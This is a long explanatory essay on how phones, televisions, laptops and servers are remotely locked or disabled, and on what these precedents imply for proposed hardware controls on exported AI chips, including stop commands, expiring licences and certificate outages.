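# Remote Disabling of Computing Devices and What It Implies for Controlling AI Chips

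## What remote disabling is and what it needs in order to work

Remote disabling means making a device stop working, wholly or in part, by a decision made away from the device. Its best-known use is against phone theft, but many laptops, televisions, machines and network terminals can also be locked or switched off remotely. In recent years researchers and some US lawmakers have proposed building a similar ability into AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. The proposals rely partly on the fact that phones already have such locks, and phones are also the easiest example for understanding how the locks work.

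### A stolen phone

The owner of a stolen iPhone can sign in to Apple's website from a borrowed computer and mark the phone as lost. According to Apple's *If your iPhone or iPad was stolen*, this takes only the account password. The site does not ask for a verification code, because the stolen phone may be the device that would receive it. The phone then locks behind its passcode. Apple also suspends the payment cards on it (Apple, 2025). If the owner had already turned on Stolen Device Protection, turning the lock off requires the owner's face or fingerprint, so a thief who watched the owner type the passcode still cannot get in.

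Another lock, Activation Lock, is meant to stop a thief who has wiped the phone from setting it up as new. It ties the phone to the owner's Apple account. According to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, the phone requests an activation certificate from an Apple server during setup. Setup can't continue without a valid certificate, and a locked phone prompts for the account details of whoever turned the lock on.

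Any system of this kind has the same six parts. The *holder* is whoever physically has the device, in this case the thief. The *authority* is whoever can cause the device to stop, here the owner, acting through Apple. The *trigger* is the event that leads the authority to act, here the owner noticing the theft. The *channel* carries the decision to the device, which for a phone is an internet connection. The *enforcement point* is where the decision takes effect. When the owner marks the phone as lost, this is the phone itself. With Activation Lock, it is the setup program, which depends on a reply from Apple's server. On recent Macs, the check happens before the main operating system starts. The *way back* is how the device returns to normal use. The owner can use a passcode, a face or an account password, and people with proof of purchase can also submit a support request, according to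 Apple's *How to remove Activation Lock*.

Each part can fail. Google lists what an Android phone needs before its owner can lock or erase it remotely: power, a data connection, a signed-in account, the Find Hub feature turned on, and visibility on Google Play. If an iPhone is offline when its owner tries to erase it, erasing starts only when the phone next connects. An owner who never turned on Find My, Apple's equivalent feature, cannot mark the phone as lost or erase it remotely. Someone therefore has to set up the capability before the device leaves the owner's control. The process for unlocking the device also needs protection. Apple advises theft victims to leave their contact details off the locked screen, because a thief could use them to trick the owner.

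The authority can be someone other than the person who normally uses the device. Schools and companies can lock the iPhones they own through a management service. Apple explains that the service contacts Apple's servers directly to lock or unlock a phone, without going through the user. This is a closer parallel to AI chips than a lock the user controls, since in most proposals the authority would be a manufacturer or a government and the holder would be a customer.

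### What keeps the holder from removing the lock

A thief who has the phone could try to replace the software that locks it. A few techniques that device makers adopted for general security make this harder, and the same techniques appear in nearly every proposal for AI chips.

*Firmware* is software that controls a device's hardware at a low level. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A check in the firmware can run before the operating system starts, so replacing the operating system does not remove it.

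A *cryptographic signature* is a number computed from a piece of data using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) gives the two main uses of signatures as detecting unauthorised changes to data and confirming who signed it. Signatures let a device tell a genuine command or update from a forged one, even over an untrusted network.

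*Secure boot* checks software signatures as a device starts. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how each piece of an iPhone's start-up software checks that Apple has signed the next piece before running it, up to and including the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone enters a recovery mode, and its user has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. Secure boot stops the holder from starting the device with a version of the software that has no lock.

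The chain of checks starts with a *hardware root of trust*, a component that the rest of the device trusts without checking and that no software update can rewrite. On an iPhone, it is a small block of read-only code, fixed in the processor at the factory, which contains the public key for verifying Apple's signatures. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) recommends hardware because malicious software cannot tamper with functions built into it.

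*Attestation* is a signed report by a device about its identity or the software it runs. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes a design with three roles. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a third party uses the verdict to decide how to treat the device. In one example, a bank's computer refuses to do business with a machine whose condition it cannot confirm. Attestation gives a distant authority some basis for deciding whether a device should go on working.

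None of these techniques disables anything by itself. A phone with secure boot and a root of trust uses them to keep out malware. They become part of a disabling system when someone adds a rule that the device runs only with the authority's permission. When people say that the technology for switching off AI chips "already exists", they may mean only that these components exist, or they may be making the much bigger claim that the complete system does.

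### Four things that people call a kill switch

"Kill switch" is the popular name for a remote disabling capability, but journalists also use it for measures that don't make a device unusable to the person who has it. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, applies it to a US bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down an AI model that cost $100 million or more to train. Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, applies it to a security product that quarantines misbehaving AI programs within milliseconds.

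Even among measures aimed at devices, the phrase covers four different actions, and the owner of the stolen phone can take all of them.

Disabling stops a device from working. For example, when the owner of a stolen phone marks it as lost, the thief cannot unlock it.

Remotely erasing a device destroys its data but leaves the hardware working. This protects a phone owner's messages and photographs, but it doesn't prevent the phone's resale. Activation Lock does, so Apple tells owners not to remove an erased phone from their Find My list, which would turn the lock off. Erasing also can't be undone, whereas an owner who gets a locked phone back can unlock it.

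Refusing service means withholding something the device depends on, without changing the device itself. For example, if a phone's owner asks the mobile carrier to suspend the account, the phone can no longer make calls through that carrier, but its camera still works and it can still join a Wi-Fi network.

Observing shows the owner where the phone is on a map but changes nothing on the device. Apple advises owners to call the police rather than retrieve the phone themselves, so observing achieves something only if somebody else acts.

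Disabling a device and refusing it service are not always distinct. If a device can do nothing without a remote service, refusing the service disables it in practice. With Activation Lock, for example, a server withholds a certificate that the phone needs, so nobody can set the phone up.

Observing and disabling are easier to tell apart, but people often confuse them in the debate about chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill on smuggled AI chips, is being considered by Congress for the annual US defence law. Its central requirement, in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, is that exported chips have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). *Diversion* means moving an exported product to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Verifying diversion is a form of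 observing, so a chip could meet the requirement and still work normally in a smuggler's data centre.

### Why AI policy is interested in chips

Developers of large AI models need data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world. Hardware is physical, and a chip that one party holds is unavailable to everyone else, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The most advanced models also need a great deal of hardware. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs more than quadrupled each year over the preceding decade, and that leading developers typically use over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anyone who wants to train such a model in secret first has to obtain a warehouse full of equipment.

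Few companies can supply that equipment. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes crucial machines for the factories. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that every cutting-edge AI chip could carry the same control mechanism if a small number of allied countries agreed. The effect on other electronics could be small, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, by the estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. But agreement among the allies may be hard to reach. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy on chip exports inconsistent. The US scrapped a sweeping Biden administration rule in May 2025 and has loosened controls since. The paper argues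 that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a steadier US position to follow.

The United States already restricts where its best AI chips may go, but an export licence controls a chip mainly before it leaves the country. After that, the government depends on paperwork, inspections and honest buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added in written testimony that no company could stop the smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

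Remote disabling appeals to policymakers because it would still work after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as ongoing enforcement rather than a single check at the point of sale. If a chip turned up in a forbidden country, the authority could withhold the signal that lets it run. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that new chips should have to prove their location securely to function. The location check would then disable a chip automatically, without a human official deciding what to do.

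### The argument from precedent

Advocates of on-chip controls often cite remote disabling in ordinary devices as evidence that AI chips could be remotely disabled too. CNAS stated in January 2024 that much of the necessary functionality was already in wide use, and gave as examples the iPhone's blocking of unauthorised applications, Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres, and the security hardware that some video games use against cheating. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, has made a narrower claim. He told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips exists and that Nvidia's chips already contain much of it, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, which notes that this may not extend to the technology for disabling them.

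Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The capability exists. People already disable ordinary devices from a distance.
2. It works against unwilling holders, who have the device in their hands and want it to keep running.
3. It carries over to AI chips.
4. It is better than the alternatives, and safe enough to have.

If all of these claims hold, there is a good case for building the capability into AI chips, but each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

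Showing that remote disabling is possible requires cases in which someone else's decision stops a whole device, as well as examples of the components. It also requires knowing where the lock is enforced, because a lock in an app is a very different precedent from a lock in a circuit.

Saying that a remote lock works against unwilling holders can mean that the lock holds or that it changes how people behave. Apple claims the second when it says Activation Lock dramatically reduces the commercial value of a stolen iPhone, but it gives no figures. Apple also expects thieves to strip locked phones for parts, so it has linked the screen, battery and face sensor of newer models to the original phone. Unwilling holders look for whatever value remains in a locked device, so evidence that the lock works has to cover that response too.

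Whether remote disabling can work on AI chips as it does on phones depends largely on who holds the device. A street thief has little equipment and wants a quick sale, while the holder of a diverted AI chip could be a state or a company with its own engineers. CNAS favours on-chip controls but wrote that commercial versions of these technologies generally do not protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to secure them adequately. Even the feasibility of tracking chips is disputed. The US chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act potentially infeasible, while Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip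 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The last premise compares remote disabling with alternatives such as inspections, location checks with no power to disable, and renting out computing power over the internet so that the chips never leave a supervised building. The comparison includes safety, because anyone who stole or misused the authority's power could stop machines that other people rely on. This is the main objection in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also addresses the comparison with phones. Nvidia argues that features such as remote wipe are optional software under the user's control, whereas a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that the user could not remove. It likens the kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sees the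 main obstacle as political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off.

Some advocates ask for less than an active system of control. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop tools that governments could later decide whether to use, and CNAS notes that security features built into chips do not have to be used immediately. An attacker could still look for a way into a dormant switch, so the safety question remains.

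## Stop commands and expiring permissions

An authority can disable a device remotely in two ways. It can send a working device a *stop command*, which is an instruction to stop, or it can issue an *operating licence*, a signed permission that expires, and then decline to renew it. A stop command works only if it reaches the device, but a device that needs a licence will stop when the licence expires even if it receives no message.

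Marking a stolen iPhone as lost sends it a stop command. Pay-as-you-go solar systems use an expiring licence and run only for as long as the customer has paid.

### What happens when the device is offline

The authority signs a stop command and sends it to the device, which checks the signature and locks itself. An offline device, such as an iPhone that its owner is trying to erase remotely, keeps working until it next connects, which may never happen. The authority can't tell from the lack of a reply whether the device is broken, sitting in a drawer or still in use.

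A licence usually starts with a request from the device. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design in which the device generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which signs a licence for that number alone, so the holder cannot reuse a licence. The device checks the signature and adds to an allowance, which counts down as the device works. The device stops when the allowance reaches zero, so an offline device can keep working only until then.

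A licence can cover a period of time or an amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences for AI chips as temporary passwords, each good for a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows. A licence with an expiry date needs a clock that the holder cannot change.

Licences can be renewed without the internet. Petrie suggests using satellite links in emergencies, or carrying new licences to the chips on a storage device. A law-abiding holder can therefore keep an offline machine running as long as someone brings it new licences in time.

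### Why a holder can block a stop command

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can check and restrict what the chip does. In a footnote to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch for such a device, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches it and can block any stop signal.

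This assumes that the holder controls every route into the device. That is plausible in a data centre, where the holder owns the building and the cables and can shield the equipment from radio signals. It also assumes that the device is worth having without an outside connection. AI chips are, because a cluster of them can train a model on a private network. Finally, the holder must expect a stop command and want to avoid it. If all of this is true, the stop command fails, because a blocked command has the same effect on the device as no command, and a device designed to run until told to stop will keep running.

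The footnote's argument rules out relying on a stop command against a determined holder, but it doesn't show that a licence would succeed. Blocking messages doesn't help the holder of a licensed device, but forging a licence or removing the check would. A licence is therefore only as reliable as the hardware that checks it, which is why the flexHEG proposal includes the enclosure.

Web browsers have had the same problem for years. A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. If someone steals the site's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and a browser can check with the issuer whether it has been revoked. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains why this check gives little protection. An attacker impersonating a website usually controls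 the visitor's connection and can block the check. Browsers have generally accepted the certificate when no reply comes, which lets the attacker through. If they rejected it, anyone who knocked out the issuer's server would make a large number of websites unreachable.

The post suggested solving this with certificates that last only days. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, now offers them. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced certificates valid for 160 hours and gave the unreliability of revocation as a reason for using them. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, said in its plans for these certificates that they would not contain the addresses browsers use to check for revocation, which means they rely on expiry instead of a stop command.

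This is good support for the reasoning in the flexHEG report, because the engineers reached the same conclusion while working on an unrelated problem. The chip case is harder in one respect, because the holder of a diverted chip wants the check to fail and controls both the chip and its connection, whereas a person browsing the web wants the check to work and the attacker controls only the connection.

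### Where a stop command is enough

A stop command works well when the device's operator will cooperate. If a court orders a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines, the company can do it immediately, without waiting for a licence to expire.

It also works on a device that is useless without a network. A thief can keep a stolen phone offline to avoid the lock, but then the phone can't make calls. Starlink's allowlists, which determine which satellite terminals may connect, work for a similar reason.

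Some holders can block only part of the traffic. ImperialViolet gives the example of a malicious program that arrives by email with a stolen signature. An attacker who can send an email usually can't block the recipient's connection to the certificate issuer, so checking for revocation makes this attack much harder.

An authority can also combine the two methods. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless its owner regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. The updates would deliver new rules, so an owner who blocked the updates could avoid the new rules for at most three months before the chip stopped working. The authority could shorten the interval in an emergency.

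### How long a licence should last

Suppose the holder of an AI chip renews its 30-day licence the day before smugglers divert the chip. Even if the authority learns of the diversion immediately and refuses the next renewal, the chip can run for 29 more days. With a 24-hour licence, it would run for at most a day. But if the service that issues 24-hour licences failed for a day, every chip would stop, including those of customers who had broken no rules.

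The table below extends this example, assuming that devices renew only when their licences run out and that renewal times are evenly spread.

| Licence length | Longest a device can run after the authority stops renewing | Share of law-abiding devices that a one-day failure of the issuer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | About 3% |
| 7 days | 7 days | About 14% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | All |

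Renewing licences early protects law-abiding users when the issuer breaks down. If devices renewed their 30-day licences whenever ten days were left, no device would stop during a failure of less than ten days. But a diverted device would also run for at least ten days after the issuer refused to renew its licence. In general, a diverted device can run for at least as long as the longest failure it could survive, because no licence arrives in either case and the device cannot detect whether the issuer has refused or broken down. Spare licences have the same drawback. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests storing several on each chip to avoid interrupting its users, but a smuggler could use them too.

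These figures count from the moment the authority refuses to renew, which may be long after the diversion. If the authority takes 60 days to discover the diversion, and the smuggler can keep renewing until then, the chip runs for up to 61 days with a 24-hour licence and up to 90 days with a 30-day one. The shorter licence cuts the smuggler's time by about a third, but makes every other customer depend on daily renewal. Short licences help much more when the authority detects diversion quickly.

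Website operators now face this choice when they pick a certificate lifetime. *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available* (Ristić, 2026) compares the margins for error. An operator who starts daily renewal attempts 30 days before a 90-day certificate expires has about thirty chances to replace it. A six-day certificate leaves about three chances, so a company using them needs staff on weekend shifts. About fifteen times as many certificates must also be issued. Let's Encrypt has kept six-day certificates optional because not every operator has automated renewal or is comfortable with such a short lifetime, but it is cutting its default lifetime from 90 days to 45.

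Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied a similar trade-off for workstations that keep temporary copies of files from a shared server. Each workstation gets a lease on a file, and while the lease lasts, the server won't let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire before allowing changes. Shorter leases reduce this wait but require more renewals. They calculated that, for a file used by only one workstation, a ten-second lease would cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of the number needed with no lease. Total traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired, so there was little reason to make leases longer. The workstation also had to treat its lease as slightly shorter than the server did, to allow for delivery time and differences between their clocks.

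Gray and Cheriton's result concerns machines that crash rather than holders who cheat, but it still suggests lengthening a chip's licence only until further lengthening no longer noticeably reduces the overhead or risk of renewal. For a chip, the main problem with renewal is the risk that the issuer is unavailable, so the right length depends on how long an outage could last. Petrie proposes licences valid for days, to allow time to restore communication by another route.

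The issuer can also make outages rarer. Nvidia runs a licensing service for some of the software that customers use on its data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *License System User Guide*, a computer leases a licence over the network when it starts up, and a computer without a network connection can use a locally stored licence file. Customers can run the licence server in their own building, with up to eight backup servers in case it fails. A local server makes the customer less dependent on Nvidia, but it also reduces Nvidia's control, because in recent versions the file that the customer loads onto it is valid for three years. The service enforces payment for software features, so it is not a precedent for switching off the chip.

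Backup servers don't help if the authority loses the secret keys it uses to sign licences. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The flexHEG report suggests that a chip without a valid licence could fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as work on small clusters, to make any lapse less damaging. Petrie and colleagues admit that this is technically difficult, because the authority could not reliably force users to install fixes if someone found a loophole in the basic rules.

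### Nuclear weapons that need a code

Nuclear weapons are probably the best-known machines that need permission to work. A *permissive action link* prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters a particular code, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The United States introduced these links in the 1960s, partly because allied pilots were sitting in aircraft loaded with American bombs.

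A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon locked until it receives a code, so nobody has to send a command to disable it, as they would with a remote off-switch. Some US weapons also have a separate command disablement system that makes the warhead inoperable, which a person must activate manually.

The link has the main advantage of an operating licence, which is that a thief gains nothing by cutting off communications. It also has the main disadvantage, which is that a break in communications could prevent an authorised launch, since US missile and bomber crews need an authorisation code from outside. That would break the "always" half of what the Department of Defense describes as an informal "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and never detonate otherwise. For decades, US missile submarines operated without such links,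 partly because it is hard to get a message to a submarine at sea.

Permissive action links have two weaknesses as a precedent for AI chips. First, a nuclear weapon stays locked for almost all of its life and needs the code to be used at most once, while an AI chip runs continuously for years and would need permission repeatedly. Second, the military guards the weapons, so the lock is only one of several barriers, while a company that buys AI chips guards them itself. The links show that a government can require permission for the use of its own equipment, which is much easier than requiring it for equipment it has allowed someone else to buy.

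### Devices that stopped by accident

Expiring permissions have also disabled consumer devices by accident. On March 7, 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working because Oculus had forgotten to renew the certificate showing that the headset's PC software was genuine. Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018) explains that the company could not simply send out a new certificate, because its usual update system depended on the expired one. Oculus released a patch about 20 hours after first acknowledging the fault, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018), and offered affected users $15 in store credit. Sophos News reports that the fix came some hours earlier, at midnight.

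The outage shows that expiry can stop a whole product line without anyone sending a message, and that a device must still be able to accept a new permission after the old one expires. But it is poor evidence that expiry would stop a holder who resists, because the check relied on the date on the owner's PC, and some owners got their headsets working again by setting the clock back.

A similar fault affected Google's Chromecasts, small devices that play video and music from the internet on a television or speaker. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) reports that a certificate behind the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio expired on March 9, 2025, after ten years. Owners saw a message that their device was untrusted. Google (2025) began sending out a fix on March 13, which only reached Chromecasts that were online, and declared the problem solved on March 17. Many owners had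 reset their Chromecasts to factory settings to try to fix them, and then couldn't set them up again. They needed a new version of Google's Home app, which did not reach all users until March 20, eleven days after the certificate expired.

Even a ten-year certificate carries a risk, because a task that comes up once in ten years is easy to forget. The devices all failed together because they relied on a shared certificate. If each device had its own licence, with its own renewal date, a fault in the renewal system would stop only a few devices at first, and the issuer could notice the problem before it spread. ISRG also argues for six-day certificates on the grounds that they practically force operators to automate renewal.

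During the outage, the Chromecasts could still play video through unofficial apps such as VLC, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*, because Google's own apps, not the Chromecasts, rejected the expired certificate. The check ran in software on the owner's phone or computer, so an owner could avoid it by using different software.

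## How far the hardware does the enforcing in devices already sold

A check built into a chip would have been much harder for Chromecast owners to avoid than one in an app. Most locks that companies sell fall somewhere between the two, so whether a lock is "hardware-enforced" is a matter of degree. Four questions help to place a lock on the scale:

1. Where does the check run? It may run in an app, the operating system, the firmware or a circuit. It can also run outside the device altogether, as when a mobile carrier refuses to connect a stolen phone.
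2. Does the lock survive reinstalling the software? Anyone reselling a stolen computer will probably erase it first, and a lock stored among the owner's files would disappear with them.
3. Does the lock need a network? It may need one to engage, to open, or not at all.
4. Who can undo it? If anyone standing at the machine can, the lock offers little resistance, even if it is built into a chip.

In practice, a "hardware-enforced" lock is usually firmware running on protected hardware rather than circuits alone. Xiaoyu Ruan of Intel explains why in *Cyber Security in the Mobile Age* (2014), part of a book on the security hardware in Intel's products. A company can patch software cheaply, but it may have to recall a chip with a faulty circuit. Intel's compromise was to run firmware on a small, dedicated processor. This firmware is harder to attack than ordinary software, and Intel can still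 update it. The updates are slow, though, because computer makers have to test each one first, which takes weeks or months, and some never reach users.

### Phones that stay locked after a reset

According to Apple, Activation Lock on an iPhone runs in the setup program, just after the user chooses a Wi-Fi network. The setup program is part of the operating system, so the check is ordinary software. The hardware protects that software through secure boot, which keeps whoever holds the phone from replacing it.

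According to Apple, the phone checks with the company whenever someone activates or restores it, so a thief who erases the phone faces the check again. A phone that is already set up doesn't repeat the check in daily use. Activation Lock alone won't stop a thief from using a phone that was unlocked when stolen, so the owner also has to mark it as lost.

Macs with Apple's own processors run the check earlier, before macOS starts. The start-up software looks for a valid policy file and compares values in it with values in a secure storage chip. If the file is missing or the values don't match, the Mac starts a recovery system instead of macOS. The recovery system contacts Apple's activation server and, if the Mac is locked, prompts for the owner's account details. Once the server has issued a certificate, the Mac can create a valid policy file and start macOS. After that, the Mac can start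 without contacting Apple's server as long as the file remains valid.

According to Apple, when a school or company locks a device through its management service, the locking happens entirely on Apple's servers, whatever the state of the device. An administrator could therefore lock an iPhone that is switched off, and the lock would take effect when someone next erased the phone and tried to set it up.

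Administrators and Apple can also remove the lock on the server. In February 2021 Apple began accepting online removal requests from owners in the United States, except for phones marked as lost or managed by an organisation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests* (2021). The hardware makes Activation Lock hard to bypass, but Apple's records determine which phones are locked.

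Android's equivalent, *factory reset protection*, relies on a key stored on the phone. Android creates the key when the owner first adds a Google account and puts it in a protected area that a reset does not erase, as Android Authority describes. A reset from the Settings app does remove the key, because the user has to enter the screen lock first, according to Google's *Help prevent others from using your device without permission*. A reset from the recovery menu, or through Google's service for finding lost phones, leaves the key in place, and the setup program then requires either the owner's Google account or the old PIN, password or pattern.

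Google strengthened this protection in Android 15. Android Authority reports that changes in the code suggest the phone now compares two copies of a secret every time it starts, one stored with the owner's data and the other in the protected area. Normally the copies match and the protection switches off. A forced erase destroys the copy stored with the owner's data, so the protection stays on and the phone blocks new Google accounts, screen locks and apps until the owner signs in. *PersistentDataBlockManager*, an Android Developers reference page, likewise defines the protection as active if an untrusted reset has wiped the secrets that would turn it off.

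An Android phone can detect an unauthorised reset by itself, but an iPhone has to check with a server. Both phones stay locked while offline, and the lock works even if the owner never reports the theft.

### Televisions that Samsung blocked after looting

In July 2021, during unrest in South Africa, looters took televisions from a Samsung distribution centre in Cato Ridge, KwaZulu-Natal. Samsung (2021) announced on July 28 that it had activated a system called TV Block on the sets taken from its warehouses. The company said this would disable all of their functions and so reduce the incentive to sell them, in South Africa or abroad.

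Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* describes how Samsung disables stolen televisions. The block takes effect only after the user connects the set to the internet and a Samsung server identifies it by its serial number. If Samsung blocks a set by mistake, the customer can have it restored by showing proof of purchase.

Samsung said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that TV Block was already on all of its televisions. Samsung could therefore choose which sets to block after the looting, and no shop or customer had to turn it on beforehand. This makes TV Block a closer precedent for a manufacturer's control over AI chips than a lock that each owner activates.

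TV Block is a weak example of enforcement, though. A Samsung television works by default and stops only if Samsung's server blocks it, whereas a locked iPhone can't be set up without approval from Apple's server. By Samsung's account, the block would never reach a set that stayed offline. The procedure doesn't depend on special hardware either. The television's software disables the set on instruction from the server. TV Block could still make stolen sets harder to sell, since many buyers want to stream films, but that wouldn't show that the lock is hard to avoid.

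### Firmware that puts the lock back

When companies lend laptops to their staff, an employee or a thief could delete the program that tracks and locks the machine. Absolute Software, a Canadian company, sells a product meant to prevent this. Laptop makers put the company's Persistence module into the firmware at the factory, and more than 600 million devices contain it, according to ASUS's *Absolute Persistence Introduction*. The module stays inactive until a customer buys one of Absolute's products and installs its *agent*, a program that runs in the operating system and stays in contact with Absolute's servers.

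From then on, the firmware reinstalls the agent if it is missing or disabled. Absolute Software's *Absolute Persistence* says this works even after someone has reinstalled the operating system or replaced the hard drive. It quotes a satisfied customer, a systems manager at the Rhode Island Blood Center, who described moving a drive from one computer to another. The agent appeared on both machines, including the old one with its new drive.

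Absolute's customers can use the agent to freeze a laptop. Principled Technologies' *Advantages of Intel® vPro™ Technologies for Healthcare Providers in Notebook Theft Scenarios* (2011) describes the company's test of this feature on three laptops and a tablet. An administrator requested an authorisation code, which arrived by email within a minute, then entered it with a password to order the freeze. Each machine locked the next time it contacted Absolute's server, and its screen went blank except for a message the testers had written. A passcode from Absolute's website unlocked it.

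This freeze was a stop command, so it didn't affect a laptop that stayed offline. Absolute Software later added a timer, which its *Absolute Computrace delivers automated security capabilities for offline devices* (2015) announced. The timer starts whenever the laptop disconnects from the network. If it runs out before the laptop contacts Absolute again, the laptop freezes by itself. In effect, the laptop has an expiring licence that each contact renews.

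The firmware in this system keeps the agent installed. The agent receives the decision to lock the device and carries it out, so the lock is still software, although the hardware makes that software difficult to remove.

The owner can also permanently disable the module. On older Dell computers, the firmware menu offered "activate" and "disable", and either choice was permanent, according to Dell's *Computrace*. The newer menu lets the owner enable the module, disable it, or disable it permanently. This option suits a product that protects owners from thieves. A lock meant to control the owner couldn't include it, because the buyers the authority most wanted to control would turn the lock off.

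### A laptop chipset that could lock itself

Intel went further by putting the lock in the *chipset*, the chips that connect a computer's main processor to its other parts. It launched Anti-Theft Technology in December 2008 with Absolute and the laptop maker Lenovo, and some ThinkPad T400 laptops were among the first to support it, according to Intel (2008).

The lock ran on Intel's *management engine*, a small computer inside the chipset. Ruan explains that the engine has its own processor, memory, timer and operating system, and loads only firmware that Intel has signed. It keeps running when the main operating system crashes or won't start, so reinstalling Windows doesn't affect it.

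A company first had to turn the lock on and subscribe to a service such as Absolute's. After that, several events could lock the laptop, as Intel explained in a 2011 brief:

- An administrator could send a "poison pill", Intel's name for a stop command.
- The laptop could miss its scheduled contact with the server, so that a timer in the hardware ran out.
- Someone could enter the wrong passphrase or tamper with the components, for example by removing the hard drive.

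A locked laptop would not start its operating system and displayed only a message, which could include the owner's contact details. The chipset could also withhold a piece of data that the laptop needed to decrypt its hard drive. This left the files intact, but even someone who knew the encryption passphrase could not open them.

Principled Technologies tested the timer by switching off the four laptops and turning them back on after the timer was due to expire. All four displayed a message that the "Disable Timer" had expired. The testers could unlock them with a password chosen in advance or with a recovery password, which Absolute's website generated when they entered an identifier from the locked screen. They typed the recovery password in by hand, so the locked laptop did not need to be online. According to the report, a thief could not get past the lock by replacing the hard drive and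 reinstalling the operating system.

Intel paid for these tests, which checked whether the features worked as advertised. They are good evidence that the capability existed on ordinary commercial laptops, but little evidence of how it would have fared against a determined holder, because they didn't check whether a skilled attacker could defeat it. Intel warned in its own brief that no computer system can provide absolute security.

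Intel built both a stop command (the poison pill) and an expiring permission (the timer) into the same product, but the hardware could enforce only the timer by itself. According to Ruan, only one program on the management engine, the remote-management feature described below, could use the network directly. Other security programs on the engine relied on software in the main operating system to pass messages along. The poison pill therefore had to travel through software that the holder might control, while the timer needed nothing outside the chipset.

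Intel later withdrew the product for reasons that are not clear. Intel's *Product Change Notification*, from September 2013, says demand had shifted to other Intel products, but it covers only the cards that Intel sold to activate the service, not the feature in the chipset. WinMagic, an encryption company whose software could manage the lock, says in *How To Configure Intel Anti-Theft (Intel AT) from the SecureDoc Enterprise Server* that Intel cancelled support in all regions in April 2014 and took down its servers. Ruan gave January 2015 as the end of the technology's life. None of these accounts mentions a security failure or says whether the lock had reduced theft, so the withdrawal is poor evidence for or against hardware locks.

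Intel's Anti-Theft Technology shows that a lock in a chipset can outlast the service meant to open it. Intel's *Error Message* is a help page for people whose computers display the message that Anti-Theft Technology has disabled them. According to the page, Intel discontinued one version of the service on March 31, 2015, all subscriptions have expired, and support ended that December. Intel last reviewed the page in September 2023, almost eight years after support ended.

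### Remote power switches in servers and office computers

AI chips usually work inside servers, and administrators can already switch many servers off remotely. A large server often has a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer that monitors conditions such as temperature and voltage. Ruan explains that this controller, together with equipment for remote access to the screen and keyboard, lets an administrator turn the server off and on again from elsewhere. Dell's DRAC and HPE's iLO are examples that follow a common industry standard, according to bitkeks.

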